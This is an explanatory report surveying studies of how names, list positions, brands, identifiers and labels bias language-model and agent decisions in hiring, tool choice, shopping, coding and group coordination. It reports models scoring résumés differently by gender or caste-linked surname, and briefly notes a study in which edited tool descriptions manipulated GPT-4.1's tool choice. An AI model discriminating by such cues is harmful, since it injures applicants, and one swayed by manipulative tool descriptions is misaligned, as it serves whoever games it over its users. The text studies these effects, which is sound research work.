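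The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore varied the description separately from the line with the name, title and pronouns on 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much the male version of each raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

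| Model | Name line, ordinary recruiter | Description, ordinary recruiter | Name line, senior expert | Description, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The description had an effect in all eight cases, but the name line had an effect in only four. In those four, the effect may come partly from "Mr." or "he/him", which state the gender directly.

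Models can favor women in interview decisions and men in pay, because these are separate questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested both hiring and pay decisions in models from around 2023. The models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them offered women lower pay. An audit of interview decisions alone would have missed the pay gap.

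### Why a name differs from an option letter

If a model prefers the letter B, shuffling the options spreads the error across all of them. But a person has the same name on every application, so a two-point gap between names affects the same people each time. Because names signal race and gender, it also affects the same groups. A consistent gap is therefore discrimination as well as an unreliable decision, whichever group it favours.

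In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race or sex. Kline and colleagues explain that, whatever the motive, an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race or sex. This is true even if the name helped to predict how well the applicant would do the job.

As with filenames, people's names can have large effects on single cases even when the average effect is near zero. Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which have constitutional protection, and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B scored one IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, from the first group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, from the second. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a legal résumé 78 for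 Sneha Yadav, whose surname the researchers placed in the protected group, and 55 for Sneha Jha. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, so they are extremes, and random variation between repeated runs may have contributed to the gaps.

Gao and colleagues note that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which means they must be assessed and monitored.

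The main American court case concerns Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, but the judge doubted this argument (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026), but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

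## Do different names for the same thing change a model's choices?

Renaming something changes a model's choice mainly when the options are otherwise almost equal, or when the new name is misleading. Among tools that do the same job, a tool's place in the list usually matters more than its name. Models choose a well-known brand over unknown brands when the products are otherwise identical, but they usually switch to an unknown brand if its rating is slightly better. Many names also carry useful information, so a worse result after renaming does not always mean the model is biased.

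### Tools that do the same job

An agent acts through tools, which are programs or online services it can call to do things like send an email or look up the weather. The model chooses from a list that gives each tool's name, description, and parameters (the fields the model has to fill in), but it can't see how the tool works.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, put together ten groups of five services that do the same job, with 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Seven models received each request five times, with a different service at the top of the list each time. If *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to service *i*, the bias towards particular services is

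½ × Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/5|.

The service bias is the share of choices that would have to move to a different service to make the split even. The same formula, applied to places in the list, gives the position bias. With five options, neither score can exceed 0.8. A model that always called the first tool would score 0.8 for position and 0 for service, because each service is listed first equally often.

| Model | Bias towards particular services | Position bias |
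|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

The middle column reflects differences in the services' descriptions and parameters as well as their names. When the researchers replaced every name with a random 20-character string, choices shifted in no consistent direction, and by less than when they scrambled the descriptions. Scrambling the descriptions and parameters together shifted about 45% of Gemini's choices. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that GPT-4.1 used tools with suitably edited descriptions over ten times as often as tools with the original ones.

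Some of the preference for particular services may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on text about one language-detection service. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give.

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) compared tools that differed in only one field, apart from a random two-letter suffix that told them apart. Five current models chose among the tools with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Changing a tool's name, for example from "create_issue" to "create_github_issue", had an effect distinguishable from zero in only 6 of 29 estimates. Changing the name of the server that offers the tool had such an effect in 19 of 29, but not always in the same direction.

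Position in the list had a much larger effect than the tools' names. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models called the one listed first in 92 to 100% of trials. More reasoning might weaken this position bias, although the models in *BiasBusters* reasoned briefly in writing before each choice and still showed it.

A difference between tools that matters to the user can outweigh the order in which they are listed. In another test, one of two email tools had an extra field for sending a copy to a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models called the first-listed tool in 81 to 100% of trials. When the request asked for a copy, all five models called the tool with the extra field every time, even if it was listed second.

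### When a tool's wording misleads

Renaming a tool's parameter had a large effect on models' choices when the new name suggested a different kind of input. Li and colleagues took two identical email tools and renamed the address field in one from "to" to "receiver". The models still chose the renamed tool 35 to 51% of the time. When the new name was "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1 to 10% of the time.

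An ID is usually a code rather than an email address, so the models had some reason to avoid that tool. They had been using the name to fill in missing information, and their preference largely disappeared once both tools included the same description of the field.

Relying on the name could still cause errors. When only the tool with the "recipient_id" field could send copies, three of the five models chose it in only 53 to 67% of the trials where the user asked for a copy. In the rest, they called a tool that couldn't send one.

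### A product's place on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and number of reviews, and asked three models to buy one. Their statistical model has the same form as Zheng and colleagues' product model for option letters:

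*P*(product) ∝ e^(appeal of the product) × e^(bonus for its place).

For example, Claude Sonnet 4's bonus for the top row was 1.22, which multiplies a product's weight by 3.4. The table shows what the estimates imply for eight identical products. Each would get 12.5% of the choices if position made no difference.

| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
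| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second | 27% | Bottom row, first | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first | 37% | Bottom row, third | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third | 20% | Bottom row, second | 6% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price by 113% without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the possible increase was only 17%. Strong position effects remained when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference. The bias did change when Gemini 2.5 Flash was updated from its preview version, which slightly favoured the bottom row, to its official release, which favoured the top.

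Results from 2026 on position bias are mixed. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel in a list 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Most models were nearly neutral, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed little position bias when choosing songs, and less than people did.

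*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), by contrast, found that AI shoppers disproportionately chose the first product, and that with product images the choice depended almost entirely on position. The results may differ partly because the hotels varied in ways that gave a model a reason to prefer one, while the shoppers sometimes chose between identical products at slightly different prices.

Averages can hide this bias. As *A Cue's Hidden Price* points out, a shopper that always buys the first of two products will buy each one half the time if the test uses both orders equally often, so it will seem indifferent between them.

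### The first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, message the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. To test whether list position affects choices, they put three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B chose the last business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

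The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4.1, which showed the weakest preference for the first offer, still took the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third's in 13%.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had clear position biases in Allouah and colleagues' shop, where they bought directly from the page, but almost none in the simulated market's search results. In the market they contacted businesses first, so they may have chosen between equal options by the order of the replies instead of the order of the list.

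Taking the first suitable offer is reasonable if the later ones are no better, but an agent that pays immediately never finds out whether they are. Bansal and colleagues also found that when agents received 100 search results instead of three, their customers got 4% less value with GPT-4o and 65% less with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that early acceptance contributed, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

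### Known and unknown brands

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested the effect of a brand name alone. They showed three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

A small product advantage was usually enough to overcome the models' preference for real brands. When a real and an invented brand offered identical products, the models chose the invented brand about 5% of the time. When the invented brand had the smallest advantage tested in rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients, they chose it 64 to 80% of the time. The effect was weaker for Claude Sonnet. When the invented brand had a slightly better rating, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 83%, but Claude chose it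 only 22% of the time.

Like an author's name on a text, a known brand can be weak evidence of quality, especially for skincare, where buyers can't easily judge a product in advance. If the products are otherwise equal, even weak evidence can decide the choice every time. This does customers little harm, but a new company with an equally good product gets no recommendations.

The same pattern appeared with USB cables and batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare. Across all the skincare trials, specifications explained 82% of the variation in rankings, list position 6.5%, and brand 1.2%, so position again had more influence than brand. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each feature.

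### Brand and generic drug names

Many medicines have both a generic name and a brand name, such as sertraline and Zoloft. Swapping one for the other should not change a medical answer. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues as evidence that the choice of name can affect models, and its own experiments suggest one possible reason.

The ending of a generic drug name often indicates the drug's class. For example, several antibiotics, including ampicillin, end in "-cillin". Mo and colleagues added real endings to invented beginnings to make names such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models multiple-choice questions about these drugs. The models often picked the definition that the ending implied, even though they could answer that the drug did not exist. They did so less often for names with invented endings. In this test, larger models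 relied on the endings more than small ones did.

To find out how much the endings contribute for real drugs, the researchers replaced the beginning of each name, the ending, or both with nonsense. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct definition. The share that comes from the ending alone is

(*p* with only the real ending − *p* with a nonsense name) / (*p* with the real name − *p* with a nonsense name).

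If these probabilities were 0.2 with a nonsense name, 0.7 with only the real ending and 0.9 with the real name, the share would be (0.7 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 71%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ending was the main source for 206 of 653 drugs, and the full name was the main source for 157. For another 250, the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense.

A brand name such as Zoloft lacks the ending that can hint at a generic drug's properties, so a model may do worse with brand names without necessarily being biased against them. These endings can also mislead models, which sometimes attributed the properties of one drug to another with the same ending. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models also rely too much on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

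Brand names may also give a model information about who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted which names models used when they recommended a medicine. Among answers that mentioned sertraline, 16.5% included the name Zoloft when a clinician asked and 35.3% when a patient did. These figures describe the wording of the answers, not the choice of drug. If models associate brand names with patients, a question that uses one may suggest that the person asking is not a clinician.

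### Names in program code

Renaming a variable throughout a program does not change what the program does, but programmers choose names to help readers. A function's name often summarises its overall behaviour, as *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) observes, while variable names describe intermediate values.

Replacing a name with a random string removes information, and replacing it with a misleading name also adds false information. Comparing the two can show whether a model is relying on the false name or only lacks the information in the original. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which misleading or shuffled names harmed the performance of older code models more than random strings did. Lost information alone would not explain the extra harm, so those models must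 have relied on the false names to some extent.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Poisoned Identifiers*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned deliberately obscured code back into readable code but kept names that were wrong but plausible in the reconstructed program.

Neutral names do much less damage to a model's internal representation of the code. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise a variable's role from a model's internal states. Each classifier's score was how often it ranked a variable with the role above one without it, so chance is 50%. Neutral renaming lowered the score by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. A classifier that used only the names fell from 60% to 49%, so the new names no longer gave away the role. The internal states must therefore have reflected mainly how the program used the variable. The test did not measure whether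 the models' answers changed.

Names matter more when a model has to work out what a program is for. The same multiplication could calculate a tax or a tip, and without meaningful names there may be no way to tell which. *Poisoned Identifiers* cites earlier work in which removing such names severely reduced performance on such questions. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removes readable names without changing what the program does, to measure how much a model's understanding of the program's purpose depends on them.

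### Names in word problems

Personal names in mathematical word problems usually don't affect the answer. If Sophie buys three apples and eats one, she has two left, and the same is true if her name is Maria. A model that fails after such a change still has all the information it needs, although the problem may no longer match the wording the model saw in training.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found that changing only the names in a problem shifted models' scores much less than changing the numbers did. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed names and numbers together, in several languages. The changes affected Gemini 3.0 Flash less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Twi, a Ghanaian language with relatively little text for training, accuracy fell by a median of 12.1 points for open models and 13.5 for closed ones. The *GSM-Symbolic* results suggest that the numbers account for more of this loss than the names.

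## Do AI agents base choices on ID numbers?

Reasoning models often base a choice on an ID number when the choice is arbitrary and nothing else in the prompt can settle it. They treat the ID as a number and use simple arithmetic to get a yes or no from it. This works about as well as rolling dice if every agent has its own random ID. Agents that see the same ID mostly make the same choice, and IDs that begin with the same timestamp can lead nearly all agents to the same answer.

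### Models have favourite "random" answers

Some tasks need an arbitrary choice, such as breaking a tie or picking records to check. A person can make that choice by tossing a coin. A language model also picks its tokens at random, but the options are rarely equally likely.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six models 200 times each for six random numbers from 1 to 49. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only eight different sets of numbers, and one set made up half of its answers. Each model's most common set made up between 22.5% (Grok 4.5) and 68% (Perplexity's Sonar) of its answers. In a fair lottery, the chance of seeing any set twice in 200 draws is about 1 in 700. Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers store answers and return them for repeated requests, which would exaggerate the pattern. The share of Grok's most common set also depended on the prompt's wording,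 rising from 8% for a plain request for random numbers to 72% when the prompt asked for lottery numbers.

Later stages of training seem to strengthen these habits. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked two versions of the small open model OLMo 3 for a random digit from 0 to 9 and recorded the probability of each digit. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, gave every digit a probability between 6% and 14%. The version trained further as a reasoning model gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) likewise attributes number habits to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Models differ enough in their favourites that *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers to identify which model a service is running.

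Position bias affects these choices too. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", the models tended to pick "up". When "up" and "down" came first in the list, the models tended to pick "left" and "right".

Models' trouble with randomness extends beyond digits. For *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) described 448 random processes to models and compared 100 answers per process with true random outcomes. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4's answers passed a lenient statistical test for 15% of the processes, and no model reached 40%.

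A reasoning model that has to choose at random can look for something random in its input, such as an ID number. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested what happens when models do this. They built on an earlier study by Serrano and colleagues, in which models turned identifiers into numbers without being told to.

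### What a 128-bit identifier contains

A universally unique identifier (UUID) is a 128-bit number, so it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Software can create one without asking a central registry, according to *RFC 9562*, the UUID standard by Davis, Peabody and Leach. A UUID is usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), often with hyphens between groups of them.

All but six of the bits in a version 4 UUID are random. A version 7 UUID begins with 48 bits that give its creation time in milliseconds, and most of the remaining bits are usually random. Version 7 UUIDs therefore sort by age, which is useful in databases. Two created in the same millisecond start with the same digits but differ later on.

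### A group task with a target

In the main task, an agent learns that it belongs to a group and that each member either takes part or does not. The group's goal is to minimise the expected value of

(*f* − *q*)²,

where *f* is the share that takes part and *q* is a target, here 1/3. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's choices. The prompt does not ask for random choices, and it does not give the size of the group, which was four.

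| Agents taking part | Loss | Chance if each takes part with probability 1/3, independently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 = 0.111 | 20% |
| 1 | 1/144 = 0.007 | 40% |
| 2 | 1/36 = 0.028 | 30% |
| 3 | 25/144 = 0.174 | 10% |
| 4 | 4/9 = 0.444 | 1% |

The best outcome is that exactly one agent participates, which gives a loss of (1/4 − 1/3)² = 1/144. The agents would need agreed roles to reach it reliably, and the prompt did not provide them.

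Without roles, they can still choose at random. If each of *n* agents takes part independently with probability *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*p* − *q*)².

The left-hand term is the variance of *f*. It shrinks as the group grows, because the agents' chance deviations partly cancel. The right-hand term is the squared gap between the average rate and the target. With *p* = *q* = 1/3 and *n* = 4, the gap is zero and the loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4 = 1/18, or about 0.056. Ezaki and colleagues use this as their reference. (Independent agents could do very slightly better, 0.053, by taking part a little less often.)

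Now suppose that the four agents always choose alike, and that each still takes part a third of the time. All four take part with probability 1/3, for a loss of 4/9, and none does with probability 2/3, for a loss of 1/9. The expected loss is

1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9,

or about 0.222. This is four times the loss from independent choices, because agents that always agree vary as much as a single agent would (*n* = 1 in the formula). It is even twice the loss of a group in which nobody ever takes part. Yet each agent's own record would look perfect.

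### Two ways to turn an identifier into a choice

Ezaki and colleagues first tested single agents, using six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in ten settings, seven with reasoning and three without. Each model saw 64 random identifiers, in a field named "agent_id", with targets of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Two rules described most of the choices.

Under the threshold rule, an agent reads its identifier as a fraction of the largest possible value and takes part if that fraction is below the target *q*. If *q* is 1/3, an agent whose identifier starts with 382 takes part because the fraction is about 0.22, while one whose identifier starts with b48 stays out because the fraction is about 0.71. At this target, the first digit is enough to decide unless it is 5, since identifiers starting with 0 to 4 are always below 1/3 and those starting with 6 to f are always above it.

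Under the divisibility rule, an agent takes part if the identifier is divisible by 1/*q*, which is 3 when the target is 1/3. Adding the digits makes this easier to check for a 32-digit identifier, because a hexadecimal number, like a decimal one, is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is.

When identifiers are random, a third fall in the lowest third of the range and a third are divisible by 3, so either rule gives the target rate of one third. The researchers therefore chose identifiers on which the two rules agreed and disagreed equally often at that target. A rule's effect is the share of agents that take part when the rule predicts they will, minus the share that take part when it predicts they won't. The effect is 1 if a model always follows the rule and 0 if it ignores the rule. The table shows the seven settings with reasoning.

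| Model and reasoning level | Threshold effect | Divisibility effect | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, high | 0.80 | −0.06 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.70 | −0.09 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.68 | −0.05 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.62 | 0.11 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 0.31 | 0.23 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 0.02 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 0.01 | 0.16 | 69% |

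All seven settings depended on the identifier. Claude's figures are low because they average over four targets. Its divisibility effect was 0.50 at the 1/3 target, but it rarely took part at 1/4 and 1/5. Without reasoning, Sol, Luna and Claude followed neither rule, with effects of at most 0.08, so the dependence seems to require written reasoning, where a model can do arithmetic.

If the agents had chosen at random, two answers to the same prompt would have matched about half the time. Sol's matched 92% of the time, so the identifier largely determined its choice. Given the same identifier and a target between 1/5 and 1/3, Sol and the Gemini models also made the same choice as each other in 91 to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. Choices in a group that mixes these models may therefore be less independent than they appear, although nobody has tested mixed groups on this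 task.

The rules describe the models' behaviour, not the computation inside them, and they have exceptions. The researchers had predicted that the four settings at the top of the table would each show a threshold effect of at least 0.4 at every target. At a target of 1/2, all four effects were below 0.4, and two were slightly negative.

### Shared and timestamped identifiers

The group experiment used the same task with a target of 1/3. Ezaki and colleagues ran 64 groups of four agents for each model and condition, and varied only the line that held the identifier. Gemini here means Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning level.

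| What the four agents saw | Sol: share taking part | Sol: loss | Gemini: share taking part | Gemini: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% | 0.067 | 0% | 0.111 |
| A private random identifier each | 36% | 0.041 | 30% | 0.047 |
| A private random number each | 33% | 0.051 | 33% | 0.051 |
| One shared random identifier | 36% | 0.211 | 32% | 0.192 |
| Different identifiers from the same millisecond | 95% | 0.385 | 93% | 0.368 |

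With private random identifiers, both models did about as well as independent draws (0.056). Basing a choice on an ID number helped here because it gave the agents a way to differ. Without an identifier, Gemini never took part. Summaries of its reasoning from an earlier trial often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would choose alike, so it was better for none to take part than for all.

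Sharing one identifier barely changed how often agents took part, but it made them more likely to make the same choice. All four agents chose the same way in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's. If they had chosen independently at the same rates, 19% and 22% of groups would have been unanimous. The losses were close to 2/9, the loss for agents that always agree. Sol's agents also saw identical prompts when there was no identifier, but only 39% of those groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance, so identical prompts alone were not enough to cause the agreement in Sol.

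The timestamped identifiers failed for a different reason. They contain a 48-bit count of milliseconds since 1970, which can cover about 8,900 years. An identifier from September 2026 is therefore only 1/157 of the way through the range, whatever its random digits are. Under the threshold rule, every agent with such an identifier should take part when the target is 1/3, and nearly every agent did.

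After the experiment, Ezaki and colleagues split each group's loss into three parts: the squared gap between the average rate and the target, the variance the group would have if agents chose independently, and the extra variance from agents choosing alike. For Sol, the parts were as follows.

| Identifiers | Wrong average rate | Separate choices | Choosing alike | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
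| Private | 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.016 | 0.041 |
| Shared | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.153 | 0.211 |
| Same millisecond | 0.375 | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.385 |

Someone who checked only agents' average participation rate would notice the timestamp problem immediately but miss the shared identifier. Correcting the rate would not help with the shared identifier because the rate is already right.

The best evidence that the rules explain these results is that the researchers predicted them from single-agent answers alone. They forecast losses of 0.197 for Sol and 0.185 for Gemini with a shared identifier, and 0.376 for Sol and 0.340 for Gemini with timestamped ones. GPT-6 Luna, which depended less on identifiers when alone, also had smaller losses in groups, at 0.092 with a shared identifier and 0.060 with timestamped ones.

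The same approach failed when the agents' identifiers were the simple counters 1, 2, 3 and 4. These are tiny values on a 128-bit scale, so the threshold rule implied that almost every agent would take part, but Sol's four agents took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively. The models evidently treated the counters as small whole numbers.

To confirm that the timestamp caused the bias, the researchers gave single agents identifiers dated 2016, 2026 and 2036 and set much lower targets. For example, at a target of 1/170, an identifier from 2016 (1/194) is below the target and one from 2026 (1/157) is above it. Across all dates and targets, Sol took part 95% of the time when the identifier was below the target and 0.5% of the time when it was above. Adding hyphens to the same identifiers cut the 95% to 38%. Gemini showed a weaker effect in the same direction, taking part 41% of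 the time below the target and 0% above it.

*The Same Dice*, a less formal experiment, found similar clustering in a Claude model. It was published in November 2026 by Artificial Wasteland, a project that instances of Claude build, and it questioned groups of 40 fresh instances. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, all 40 answered 37. When asked for a number that few of the others would give, 18 answered 60, because they had all worked it out from the same session identifier. After a warning that their surroundings were shared, the clusters moved to 58 and 86, with nine instances each. When each instance had a private token, the group gave 32 different numbers, close to the 33 or so expected from 40 rolls of a hundred-sided die.

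### Renaming the field and asking for independence

An identifier's effect also depends on the name of the field that holds it. When Ezaki and colleagues renamed "agent_id" to "record_id" without changing the number, the threshold effect at a target of 1/3 fell from 0.84 to 0.38 for Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini. Renaming an address field to "recipient_id" similarly changed tool choice.

The new name may have made the models suspect that other agents could see the same number. In a version of the prompt with the new field name and a shorter closing sentence, 24% of Sol's available reasoning summaries mentioned a shared or identical record, identifier or prompt, compared with none under "agent_id". The researchers counted these mentions by keyword, so the evidence is only suggestive.

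In a further experiment, the researchers told each agent to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others. The table shows how much a shared identifier raised the group's loss compared with private identifiers.

| Prompt | Sol | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in "agent_id" | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Identifier in "record_id" | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Identifier in "agent_id", with the instruction to choose independently | +0.12 | +0.06 |

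With the identifier in "record_id", Gemini mostly stopped taking part (7%), so sharing an identifier could do little harm, and its zero is not a success. Sol still chose unanimously in 59% of the groups that shared a record identifier, compared with 19% expected by chance. With timestamped identifiers, the new field name lowered participation from 93% to 54% for Sol, closer to the target of a third, and from 96% to 16% for Gemini, below the target.

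Telling the models to choose independently reduced the correlation but did not remove it. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. With no identifier, Sol took part 3% of the time and Gemini never did, even though the same instruction stated the probability they should use. Asking a model to choose randomly evidently has little effect when it has no source of randomness.

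Giving each agent its own identifier worked better. When the prompt showed a private "agent_id" next to a shared "record_id", both models relied mainly on the private one, and the loss was close to that with private identifiers alone.

### How far the results reach

The experiments tested single decisions on synthetic inputs, without tools or earlier history, and every group had four members. Agents in real use often have reasons to prefer one action, and identifiers may matter much less when they do, just as option letters matter less when a model assigns one answer a high probability. Most experiments used one prompt wording and ran once. The models are closed, and most have no dated version, so the same names may later refer to systems that behave differently.

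Ezaki and colleagues made 89 predictions before collecting the data, and 21 failed. Many of the failed predictions were about how far a rule would carry over to another target, format, field name or language. The main findings about shared and timestamped identifiers held, and the shared-identifier finding held again when the researchers repeated the test. But it is hard to predict the exact rule a model will use in a new setting.

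Other irrelevant inputs can also decide an arbitrary choice. In tests without an identifier, the prompt contained a meaningless subject line in Japanese. Sol was 43 percentage points more likely to take part when the line's length, or the code number of its first character, was divisible by 3. The effect was absent in English and when reasoning was off. The researchers found these features by searching about 20 candidates, then confirmed them on new subject lines. However, only five of the 32 opening words began with a character whose code number was divisible by 3, so the model may have been reacting to those particular words.

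### Supplying the random number

Ezaki and colleagues also asked four models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. The models either tied their picks to the requests' identifiers, which made the picks predictable, or picked requests too rarely.

Giving the models a random number solved most of this problem. The researchers added a field called "random_draw" to each request without explaining its purpose. Half of the numbers were below the target rate and half above, and the models' choices matched them in 383 of 384 answers. Renaming the field "nonce", a programmer's term for a number used once, gave the same result, so the behaviour did not depend on the name "random_draw". In a larger test with ordinary random numbers, each model followed the draw in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers. All four models selected the six requests that should have been reviewed based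 on their numbers, but six cases are too few to show how reliably the models would make rare selections.

Gu and colleagues also found that models were better at using a random number than at producing one. When they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to choose evenly among seven colours, the model multiplied by seven, got about 4.5 and took the fifth colour. When given random numbers in this way, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose evenly enough among ten digits to pass a statistical test that every model had failed without them.

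The source of randomness should also leave little room for interpretation. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Without tools, the correlation between how much GPT-5.5 said it liked an activity and how often it chose that activity was 0.82. With a clock that showed fractions of a second, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. With a coin flip, it fell to 0.14. A coin flip has an obvious reading, heads for the first option and tails for the second, and so does a number that an agent compares with a target rate.

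Random numbers drawn in code can fail the way a shared identifier can. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run a short program for each choice, the results hardly varied, probably because the software restarted its random number generator from the same point every time. Telling the model to start the generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but calls made at almost the same moment could still tend to produce the same numbers.

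## How do labels on agents and options affect groups?

Labels can split a group of AI agents into factions, even when the labels are false or meaningless. In debates, agents often treat an answer differently when the prompt marks it as their own. Groups can also turn a slight preference for one of two equivalent options into near-unanimous agreement, and they sometimes agree on the option their members initially disfavoured. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models.

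### Family names, shuffled names and colours

Developers increasingly build teams of agents that run on models from several companies. An agent may learn from names or message headers which model each of the others runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information changes how well a group cooperates.

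Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of small open models, including Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen. The groups played two games. In the election game, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the group succeeds when one candidate has at least three quarters of the votes. In the exclusion game, agents vote to remove one another, which takes about two thirds of the votes, and the group succeeds when only a few agents remain. In every round of both games, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice and sees only the messages addressed to it. Groups had 20 rounds to succeed, or 30 in the exclusion game with 25 agents.

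Only the labels in the prompt differed between conditions. Without labels, the prompt described each agent to itself as "an agent" and listed the others as agent_0, agent_1 and so on. With labels, it might describe the agent as "a Gpt agent" and list another as "agent_0 (Qwen)". In the mislabeled condition, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one. In further experiments, they replaced the names with colours such as teal and coral. They ran each set-up 50 times.

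### Detecting a faction from votes

The researchers looked for factions in the record of who wrote to whom and how each recipient voted next. For each pair of agents *i* and *j*, they calculated

*w*(*i* → *j*) = (times *j*'s next vote matched the vote *i* had sent) / (times *i* wrote to *j*).

If agent 1 wrote to agent 2 in four rounds, and agent 2 voted the same way in the next round three of those times, the weight is 3/4. A match does not prove that agent 1 persuaded agent 2, because agent 2 may have planned that vote anyway.

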